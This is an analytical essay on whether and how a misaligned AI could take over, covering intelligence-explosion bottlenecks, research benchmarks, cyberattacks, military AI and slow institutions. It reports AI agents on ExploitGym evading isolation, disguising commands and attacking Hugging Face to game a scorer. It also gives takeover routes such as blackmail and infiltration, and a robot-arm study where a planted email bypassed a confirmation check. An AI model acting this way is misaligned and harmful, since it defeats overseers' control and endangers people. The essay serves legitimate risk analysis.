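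Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. A simple model of this shift gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. But an idea meant for a large model may need testing on a large model, so Whitfill and Wu also measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add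 nothing without extra experiments. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find over time that human researchers alone could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The same 27 observations therefore support opposite answers, depending on what the model counts. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on one news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could badly distort the second estimate. An Epoch AI analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite gives a very different split for OpenAI in the same year, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio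 would not distort the estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant for the whole decade, but nobody has shown that it did.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, conclude that claims in this debate rest on weak data and poorly specified models. A company could settle much of the question by randomly varying how much staff and compute its research teams get. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as using AI systems instead of human researchers, or asking managers how much faster their work would go with twice the people, twice the compute or both.

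Compute may limit the loop in another way if good new algorithms help only on ever larger training runs. Automated researchers with fixed chips might then find such algorithms but be unable to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms have helped large models more than small ones, with efficiency in the main phase of training improving about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build larger models, in which case researchers with fixed chips could look for a different kind.

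Training the most powerful systems also often takes several months. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion rather than prevent one, because a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain could allow a training run a third as long for a system ten times larger. Efficiency gains also reduce the compute that experiments need. If better algorithms made it possible to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run an experiment of that size. Cell-culture experiments don't get the same saving, so E is less rigid for AI research than for biology.

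### McGrew's ceiling and the value of choosing well

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, thinks a shortage of chips would soon limit automated research. A popular argument in Silicon Valley holds that automating half of AI researchers' work would double the pace of progress, while automating 90% would make it ten times faster and 99% a hundred times faster. McGrew rejects this because chips were already the constraint when he ran research at OpenAI in 2024. According to InternetUA, he estimates that the industry now makes about 35% of the discoveries its processors would allow. Full automation might raise this to 90%, a leap comparable to the one from GPT-4o to reasoning models such as o3. Going from 90% to 99% would then change little, and developers would again have to wait for more hardware.

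On these figures, the gain from automation is a factor of about 2.6 (90 divided by 35), and even perfect use of the chips would bring it to less than 2.9. The news report does not explain how McGrew arrived at 35%. His argument also depends on the optimum staying fixed, but it would move if better algorithms reduced the compute needed for each experiment.

The usual reply is that better researchers get more out of each experiment. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) describes research taste as a multiplier on compute, because a model that picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill with eight open-ended AI research tasks, which were kept secret so that no model could train on the answers. A sample task, published but not used in the evaluation, is to find the best selection of raw web text, in nine languages,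 for training a small language model.

The AI under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and reports the result. The AI then designs the next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard.

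Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so on average it could match the best expert's result in less than half the chip time. Because each run used one chip and ran one experiment at a time, less chip time also meant a shorter wait. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of the time taken to reach them, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

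Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more reasoning can substitute for compute. They ran an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, at four reasoning levels and found that it was more efficient the more it reasoned. Forcing it to keep reasoning between experiments made it 1.38 times as efficient as it was at its ordinary maximum setting, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. This is more direct evidence on substitution than wages and chip prices can provide, but the experiments were much smaller than an AI company's, which can occupy many thousands of chips. Ideas that work on one chip may fail at that scale.

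The tasks were also tidier than real research, with a clear score that usually took less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient. The models also did not choose which problems to work on, and other tests suggest that they are worse at this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better political economy studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

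Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a truly new component. The human experts' submissions contained none either, which weakens this result as evidence against the models. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough to invent one.

If McGrew's 35% described the experts in *TasteVal*, no model could be more than 2.9 times as efficient as they were, and at the current rate of improvement models would reach that limit within about a month. A score above it on eight small tasks would show that, in at least one setting, careful choice can get more out of compute than his figures suggest, but it would not refute him, because he was describing whole companies.

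Jaffe and Sherburn also added their result to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which had left out research taste. If AI ran the entire laboratory, the loop would sustain itself across most of the plausible range of assumptions. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, the loop would not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these extrapolations naive because both results assume that taste improves as fast in a large company's research as it does on one chip.

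### Does skill at AI research carry over to everything else?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that most work gives them nothing to practise on. Programmers leave behind the code itself, whereas negotiators and company founders mostly leave descriptions of what they did. Reed compares training a model on such descriptions to training the game-playing system AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

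His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI that improved itself in isolation would have only test scores to aim at, and might raise them without becoming more capable. Reed points to SWE-Bench, a programming test on which human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He thinks real ability will come from using AI throughout the economy and collecting the results, which is slow and expensive. If he is right, even an explosion that is supposed to be purely digital would be slowed a great deal by the time people take to put AI to use.

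Reed answers three objections. The first is that future models will learn from far fewer examples. He replies that for most tasks the relevant data does not exist at all. The second is that simulation could supply the data. He replies that a simulator cannot predict what millions of people would choose before they have chosen. The third is that an AI could learn on the job, as people do, once it had designed a good enough learning method. Reed doubts that automated researchers could tell a good method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

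His last answer is the least convincing. A data centre already holds varied problems in mathematics, programming and games, and a method that learned all of them quickly might learn other things quickly too. Cunningham and colleagues consider it possible that a narrow system optimising for benchmark scores would discover algorithms that keep learning after release from very little data. In the *TasteVal* runs with no scoring method, models built their own tests in almost every case. Claude Opus 5.0 often chose public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, and it kept about half of its efficiency. These were still machine learning tasks, so the results are weak evidence about diplomacy or business.

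Even if Reed is right, some dangerous skills are easy to practise. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. They expect such progress to extend to other work that a computer can check, including mathematics and much of programming. Breaking into computer systems also belongs in this group, because an attempt on a test network quickly succeeds or fails. Reed's argument is therefore more reassuring about an AI that has to run a country than about one that has to steal a password.

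### Better minds, same machines

In practice, companies would keep adding chips during an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from the first half of 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, capacity would grow by about a third in three months, while software with r at 3 would improve more than 32-fold. It is therefore reasonable to treat the chips as fixed for an explosion that lasts a few months.

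If experiments turn out to limit AI progress, it would stay much closer to the pace of making chips and connecting data centres. That pace depends on institutions as well as factories. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

A software intelligence explosion would not immediately add any robots, laboratories or power stations. The AI might write much better software for the existing equipment, find weaknesses in its security and plan further ahead than the people who run it. It could design a new protein or factory, but it would still have to wait for people to make either one.

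Such an explosion might barely register for months on Cotra's measure of progress in physical technology, even while the AI became far better at deception and hacking. An AI acting during that time would have to use existing computers, machines and people.

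## What could a misaligned AI do with computers and machines that already exist?

An AI limited to existing equipment might not have to be cleverer than people to defeat them, if there were enough copies of it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued this in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. The AI he describes need only be able to do whatever a person could do while working remotely from a computer, whereas earlier writers, including Nick Bostrom, had imagined a superintelligence that could invent overwhelming weapons. Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that his AI systems want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it.

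The number of copies follows from the gap between the cost of creating such a system and the cost of running it. Karnofsky adapted his figures from Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation a human-level AI would need. Training takes 10^30 operations, and one copy then uses 10^14 operations a second. The computation that trained the system could therefore run it for

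10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years. Spread over a single year, that is 300 million copies, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could look for ways to run more copies on each one.

These inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate with the same training run would give 30 million copies. Forethought estimated hundreds of thousands of copies for the models of early 2025. But even 30 million skilled workers would be a formidable opponent. Karnofsky compares them to a fast-growing population on another planet that tries to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

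Karnofsky thinks misaligned AIs would first need an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers safely, without people switching them off. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting it for them, or secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. He doubts that rivalry between AI companies would protect anyone, because the rivals' AIs might cooperate with each other. He expects some warning signs, but points out that in revolutions people go from not fighting to fighting very quickly.

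Karnofsky describes three ways AIs could win from such a headquarters: building overwhelming amounts of military equipment, developing an extremely powerful weapon such as a bioweapon, or infiltrating the world's computers so thoroughly that they could disable or control most other people's equipment. Military equipment requires factories and a bioweapon requires a laboratory, so only infiltration would work with what already exists. Having millions more AIs would make it easier to find software flaws, but it would not help them infiltrate a machine that isn't connected to a network.

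### What AI did to computers in 2026

In 2022 Karnofsky had to assume that AIs would be good at breaking into computers and would cooperate. There is now evidence about both.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who did not specialise in this kind of cryptography, halved HAWK's effective key strength in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

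Nobody was using HAWK, so the discovery endangered no working system, and the larger keys remain impractical to break. Anthropic's other main result, an improved attack on the widely used cipher AES, works only on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The model found that attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct. An attacker with a practical method could skip that month and just try it. For systems in use today, a more important result is Anthropic's earlier finding that the same model could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software the company gave it.

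An accident in the same month provided evidence about cooperation between AI agents. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software, and meant to keep each agent isolated from the others. Cotra and other investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a forbidden way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week (Cotra, 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). About 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

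Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had a cheat for every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn more about the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised one command as another. These disguises looked like small trials and were fairly easy to spot, but Cotra could not rule out that the investigators had missed better ones.

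The agents cooperated without being told to, which makes Karnofsky's assumption look less far-fetched. But they all came from one company and were taking the same test. His scenario needs AIs with different owners and unrelated work to cooperate toward a much bigger goal than a test score.

Cotra thinks the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She is judging the agents' motives and what they achieved, and everything they achieved was digital. Her estimate would look too high to anyone who thinks the hard part is getting from computers to physical power.

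A misaligned AI with money could pay people to work for it. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI blamed on North Korea. The theft shows how much money a purely digital attack can yield, but it doesn't show whether an AI could carry one out, because the attackers were people. If an AI could spend $1.5 billion freely, it could pay 15,000 people $100,000 each for a year's work.

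### From an outage to a catastrophe

According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the possibility in a September 2026 essay that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Whether that would be a catastrophe or only a very expensive disaster depends on how much physical equipment can be reached through the internet and how long people would take to get it working again.

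Past cyberattacks did serious damage, but people recovered from them. In December 2015 hackers remotely opened circuit breakers in Ukraine's power grid and cut off about 225,000 customers. Technicians drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. In 2017 the destructive program NotPetya disabled most of the computers at the shipping company Maersk. The company rebuilt its network in about ten days, helped by a vital set of records that survived on a machine in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack.

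In both cases people could repair the damage faster than the attackers renewed it. A persistent attacker would be harder to deal with. Suppose an attack knocks out each working system with probability p per day, and people need T days on average to restore it. In the long run, the share of systems out of action is

pT / (1 + pT).

If an attack disables 10% of working systems each day and repairs take two days, about 17% of systems are down at any time. If repairs take 30 days, 75% are down. An AI might keep disabling systems at a high rate by finding new flaws faster than people could fix the old ones, and it could lengthen repairs by corrupting backups as well as the systems they protect. Repairs also take much longer if the attack breaks machinery. Manufacturers usually build large power transformers to order, and a replacement can take more than a year.

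Physical delays therefore hurt the defenders here. The attacker can strike again in seconds, while people have to drive to a substation or wait for a factory to make replacements. Defenders could use AI to find and fix flaws before an attacker exploits them, as Anthropic hopes cryptographers will, as long as their own AI is not part of the attack.

The attacker also faces limits that clever software does not remove. If a network command opens a breaker, someone can still close it by hand. Many machines have mechanical safety devices, such as pressure relief valves, that work whatever the control software does. These protections weaken if companies remove manual controls or no longer employ anyone who knows how to use them.

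An outage would have to outlast the stocks of food, clean water and medicine across a large region to kill several million people, Chin's example of a catastrophe. An attack that ended within days probably would not do that, but one that prevented repairs for months might. An AI trying to survive would need electricity itself, so it could not leave the power off everywhere.

### Weapons that militaries hand over

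A blackout would not force people to obey, so an AI would still need some means of force to keep lasting control. *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that militaries are supplying one. If an army builds armed drones and lets AI control them, a misaligned AI would not need to build its own weapons or hack into existing ones.

In a scenario Cotra describes, AI agents take on more and more of the work at an AI company, until a rogue group of them controls the company and the development of its next systems. By then governments and militaries may depend entirely on those systems. The scenario includes years of physical work, but militaries do that work openly, for their own reasons, before the AI acts, so the takeover itself could then be very quick.

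American forces already use general-purpose AI in war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, through a platform called the Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. Senator Elissa Slotkin told military officials that all their services use Anthropic's products, in a hearing covered by The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The Secretary of War has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed", and Congress is not keeping pace, according to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which argues for a legal minimum of human involvement in the use of lethal force.

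President Trump has ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the existing directive does not set out how to test the newer AI systems, and that some Democrats in Congress fear the update will weaken human control.

Weapons that can attack without further human input are much older than these models. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes the Phalanx, a ship's gun that an operator can switch to algorithmic control when too many missiles are approaching. Some radar-seeking missiles find and destroy their target after launch without human supervision. Newer machines have more general abilities. The THeMIS, an Estonian ground vehicle used on the battlefield in Ukraine, can navigate by itself and may be able to select targets, according to *Military AI Needs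 Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025).

So far, general-purpose models mostly advise people, while autonomous weapons mostly run simpler programs built for one job. The killer-robot scenario requires one capable general-purpose model, or several that cooperate, to direct large numbers of these weapons. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, told interviewer Rodriguez in October 2025 that people still control most drones remotely. He expects competition for speed to eventually push humans out of the decisions, but thinks this will take decades.

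### Steckler's objections

*A critique of AI takeover scenarios* earlier criticized writers about takeover for passing over the practical obstacles. Jake Steckler, who once commanded a US military company with attack helicopters, describes many of those obstacles in detail in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026). Steckler takes the Hugging Face attack seriously but doubts that such events lead to a military takeover. An AI would have to want a takeover and be able to defeat or deter armed forces, and people would have to be careless enough to give it that ability. It could seize existing weapons, build its own, or convince militaries not to fight.

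Steckler's main objection concerns the seizure of existing weapons. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. It operates thousands of combat aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment is under guard, needs a human crew and has no internet connection. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of it, including drones. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

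An AI could take over the military only after the military had replaced much of its equipment with machines that do not yet exist. Steckler points out that most "AI-enabled" drones today have human pilots and use narrow AI, not general-purpose models. People still have to switch on small drones and load larger ones onto catapults.

He also thinks the replacement would be slow, because an organisation of that size has competing budgets, cultures and political interests. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, three decades after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019. During such a delay, people would become more aware of the risks of AI.

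Steckler accepts that an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but thinks a takeover is improbable because the AI would have to overcome all of them. He also worries that dramatic scenarios will put off the officials whom safety advocates need to persuade. He would rather advocates focused on poorly controlled AI in the military today, since many of the remedies would also reduce the risk of a takeover.

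The point about equipment is a strong objection to the kind of infiltration Karnofsky describes. An AI that seized every networked drone tomorrow would still face many soldiers with rifles, tanks and aircraft that it could not switch off. But working helicopters still need fuel, spare parts and orders, and a military that could no longer trust its messages or supply records might not know where to send the helicopters or their supplies. Steckler's experience is good evidence that an AI could not directly disable his company's helicopters, but weaker evidence that the whole force would fight effectively.

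His examples of slow change are all hardware, apart from the software that ran on the floppy disks. A military can start using a model like Claude without replacing its equipment, and the American services have done so while their aircraft and artillery remain much the same. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may select targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A crew can keep full physical control of a weapon and still fire it at whatever a computer recommends. This gives a misaligned AI influence much sooner than robots would, but a crew can also refuse, especially if ordered to attack its own side.

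The killer-robot argument also assumes that failures would happen together. If the drones ran models from different companies, one misaligned model would control only some of them. Slotkin's remark suggests that the American military services already share a supplier. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about people using AI to seize power, warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. It advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Doing so would help against a flaw in one company's model, but it would help less if models from different companies learned to cooperate.

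### General-purpose models with a robot arm

Military drones use narrow AI today, as Steckler observes, but one technical reason for this is disappearing. Robots used to need new training data whenever the task or the machine changed. General-purpose models can now control a robot arm they weren't trained to use. The model receives a camera image, writes and runs a program to move the arm, then receives another image.

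In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested whether models do this safely. They ran 36 simulated tasks in five settings, including an office, a laboratory and a kitchen-like setting with home appliances. Some requests were innocent but dangerous in context, such as wiping a power strip when the only cloth was wet. Others were openly malicious, such as drawing a hateful symbol. In the remaining tasks, the user's request was harmless, but a third party had planted an instruction in an email, a software update or the robot's control software. The researchers tested three OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and human reviewers judged the results from recordings.

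| Model | Innocent but dangerous request | Malicious request | Planted instruction | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 71% | 50% | 91% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 76% | 63% | 82% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 94% | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 86% | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 82% | 71% | 82% | 80% |

The figures show how often each model produced the unsafe outcome. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation in any recorded run. When the harm did not happen, the model had tried and failed, so the higher rates at higher reasoning effort mostly reflect greater skill. But the percentages imply only seven or eight malicious tasks per model, so the rise from 50% to 100% is a change from four out of eight to seven out of seven.

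Sun and Zhang then ran five tasks once each on a real robot arm, using GPT-6 Astra. The model completed the harmful action in all five. It rubbed a bare computer memory module with a wet tissue, spilled water over another and made three offensive drawings on a whiteboard.

These results suggest that a general-purpose model could operate unfamiliar machinery, and that its training to refuse harmful requests might not reliably carry over to physical actions. They don't show a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models did what someone had asked or failed to notice a danger, and the damage was minor. People had also already put the arm in place and switched it on, which is the kind of help Steckler says military drones still need.

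One group of tasks went the other way, using physical actions to affect a computer. Agent software often requires a person to confirm a risky action, such as installing a program. In Sun and Zhang's test, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to confirm a malicious installation by pressing a real key with the robot arm, which bypassed the software's check. Safeguards that rely on a person pressing a key are weaker when an AI can control a robot arm.

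### How unlikely is a combination of steps?

Steckler's argument from combined obstacles depends on whether the steps are independent. If a takeover needed five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the total chance would be about 3%. But the steps are not independent, because a government that trusts AI to choose targets is also more likely to let it fly drones, and an AI that can deceive its developers is more likely to deceive generals.

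Alternative routes also raise the total probability of success, as they do in Barrett and Baum's fault trees, so listing the obstacles to one route is not enough to estimate that total. If seizing weapons, building them and persuading militaries not to fight each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. These numbers are only illustrations, and Steckler would put them much lower.

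The route that depends least on new hardware is persuading militaries not to fight. Steckler describes an AI that threatens or deceives leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, or that gains control of something powerful enough, such as the American nuclear arsenal, to make resistance look too dangerous. Scharre is already deeply concerned about the instability AI could bring to nuclear systems. An AI that could repeatedly switch off a power grid might make a similar threat. In each case, leaders would have to believe the threat and give the order, and their forces would have to obey it.

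## Do slow institutions hold back the AI or the people who would stop it?

Slow institutions can protect people or expose them, depending on who is waiting for a decision. An AI that needs a general to stand down has to wait for the general to decide, but people who want to shut the AI down may also have to wait for a company board, a regulator or several governments. Researchers who doubt that AI will change society quickly stress how long organisations take to adopt new tools, while those who fear a takeover stress how long organisations take to agree on anything, including a shutdown.

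### The case for slow adoption

Narayanan and a fellow computer scientist, Sayash Kapoor, made the best-known case for slow change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products as separate stages. Each stage can only move so fast, so a sudden jump in AI's abilities need not change society suddenly. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, and controlling AI to become a growing share of human work. They reject the idea of a fast takeoff, though they describe their forecast as the median outcome, not a certainty.

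In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, so their argument about pace doesn't rely on AI staying weak. They think the pace of human and organisational change will limit social transformation more than AI's abilities will. They accuse many AI chief executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, of assuming that a superintelligence would easily overcome these limits.

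Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If AI discovers drugs quickly and clinical trials still take years, they ask how to speed up the trials. This is sensible medical policy, but it makes slow institutions harder to rely on as a defence, because many well-meaning people are trying to make them faster, and some of their reforms would also shorten the delays a misaligned AI would face. Kapoor and colleagues also want society to become more resilient, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

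### Adoption so far

American businesses have adopted AI steadily but not explosively. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of them told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and that the share was about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about any business use. On that broader measure, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that rate, half of American businesses would be using AI about three years later. Use is more common at large companies, at 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49, according to a chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026).

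Most of these firms have not changed much. In the survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7% of businesses reported that AI had not affected their total employment in the past six months, and Tabarrok notes that the rest divided about evenly between increases and decreases. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives had seen no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

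Software is a harder test, because programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows how much each kind of output rose after developers adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, or agents that work alone.

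| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of the old level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

More new apps also reached the main app stores, but people's total use of newly launched apps did not grow. Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort that follows it, which makes the two strong complements. To see what that means, suppose a stage combines incoming code X and human effort H with equal weight. An elasticity of 0.25 gives

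output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If X and H both start at 1, output is also 1. If X then grows without limit while H stays at 1, output never exceeds the cube root of 2, about 1.26. Unlimited free code would therefore raise the output of that stage by at most 26%.

These results fit Kapoor and Narayanan's view better than a forecast of instant transformation, though the gap may not last. Quartz (2026) pointed out that code written now may reach users months later, and that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers expect better AI to relieve some of the human bottlenecks. The ceiling of 1.26 assumes that companies keep people in the process. A company that let AI approve and release its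 own changes would not be bound by that ceiling, but it would no longer know what it was releasing.

Self-driving cars took far longer to spread than chatbots. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009 and opened driverless rides to the general public in 2020. In Waymo's published analyses, its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example of defending the status quo at the expense of progress. Regulators can also stop a company abruptly. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Waymo's rival Cruise hit a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, judging that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide within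 days.

However, average AI adoption across the economy is a poor guide to the risk of an AI takeover. A misaligned AI would gain little from use by a typical small business, but much more from use by an AI company or the armed forces, which already rely on AI more than most employers do. A few powerful organisations could be months from depending on AI even if full automation of the economy is decades away.

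### Handing over the keys

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how such dependence might grow. MIRI is a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, but the essay's views are its author's, not those of the whole institute. The essay mainly argues that a superintelligence would not have to seize the power grid or the financial system, because people would willingly put it in charge and then miss any chance to take control back. The argument rests on three premises, about competition, dependence and agreement.

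Competition favors the firms that delegate the most to AI. The essay describes two investment firms with equally powerful trading AIs. One employs a team to understand every recommendation before acting on it, and the other does whatever its AI recommends. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns far more. Checking would also become harder as AI improved, since people would most want its help with problems too complicated for them to follow. Firms buy the best system they can afford, and the system most able to threaten humanity would also be the best at ordinary work, so it would probably be running much of the economy before it did anything hostile.

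Dependence then makes the AI harder to remove, and each new generation of AI makes it harder still. In the essay's example, a hospital that adopts AI goes from saving a hundred patients a week, which was normal a year earlier, to saving two hundred. Removing the AI would then mean letting a hundred people die each week whom the hospital could have saved.

Finally, a shutdown would need agreement that does not exist. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered turning off the nation's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so Americans voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead. A shutdown of advanced AI would last longer and cost more, might need many countries to act together, and would require people to believe in a threat that others had reasons to deny. There would also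 be no obvious moment to act, because today's systems are too weak to justify a shutdown and experts would disagree about whether later ones were dangerous enough. According to MIRI's essay, nobody has built an off switch for advanced AI, so it is unclear what would happen if a president ordered every laboratory to stop.

Judging by the adoption figures, the premise about dependence looks overstated for now. The essay suggests that people are arguably already as dependent on AI as Americans were on electricity in 1931, when roughly two-thirds of American homes had power. But most firms that use AI today report no effect on their productivity, so they could presumably give it up easily. Dependence could grow faster than adoption, though, because a firm that already uses AI can dismiss the people who know how to work without it.

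The trading example leaves out what happens when the AI is wrong. In 2012 faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes and ended its independence. Customers, insurers, courts and regulators all punish organisations that cannot explain a disaster, so a firm that never checks its AI may fail before it can outcompete its rivals. This accountability slows delegation to AI, particularly in medicine, aviation and banking. It works best against systems that fail often and visibly. If a misaligned AI performed superbly until it acted against people, customers and courts would have nothing to punish before then, and its good record would give people a reason to check it less. Accountability can also become a formality, with an employee approving hundreds of decisions a day without reading them.

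### When people did stop a technology

Governments have halted valuable technologies more decisively than the Edison story suggests. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, regulators in China, Europe and the United States grounded the aircraft within three days, and American regulators kept it grounded until late 2020. Japan went further after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. Nuclear power had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity, but 14 months later every reactor was offline, mainly because operators had closed them for inspection and could not get approval to restart. This is strong evidence against the claim that societies never give up something they depend on.

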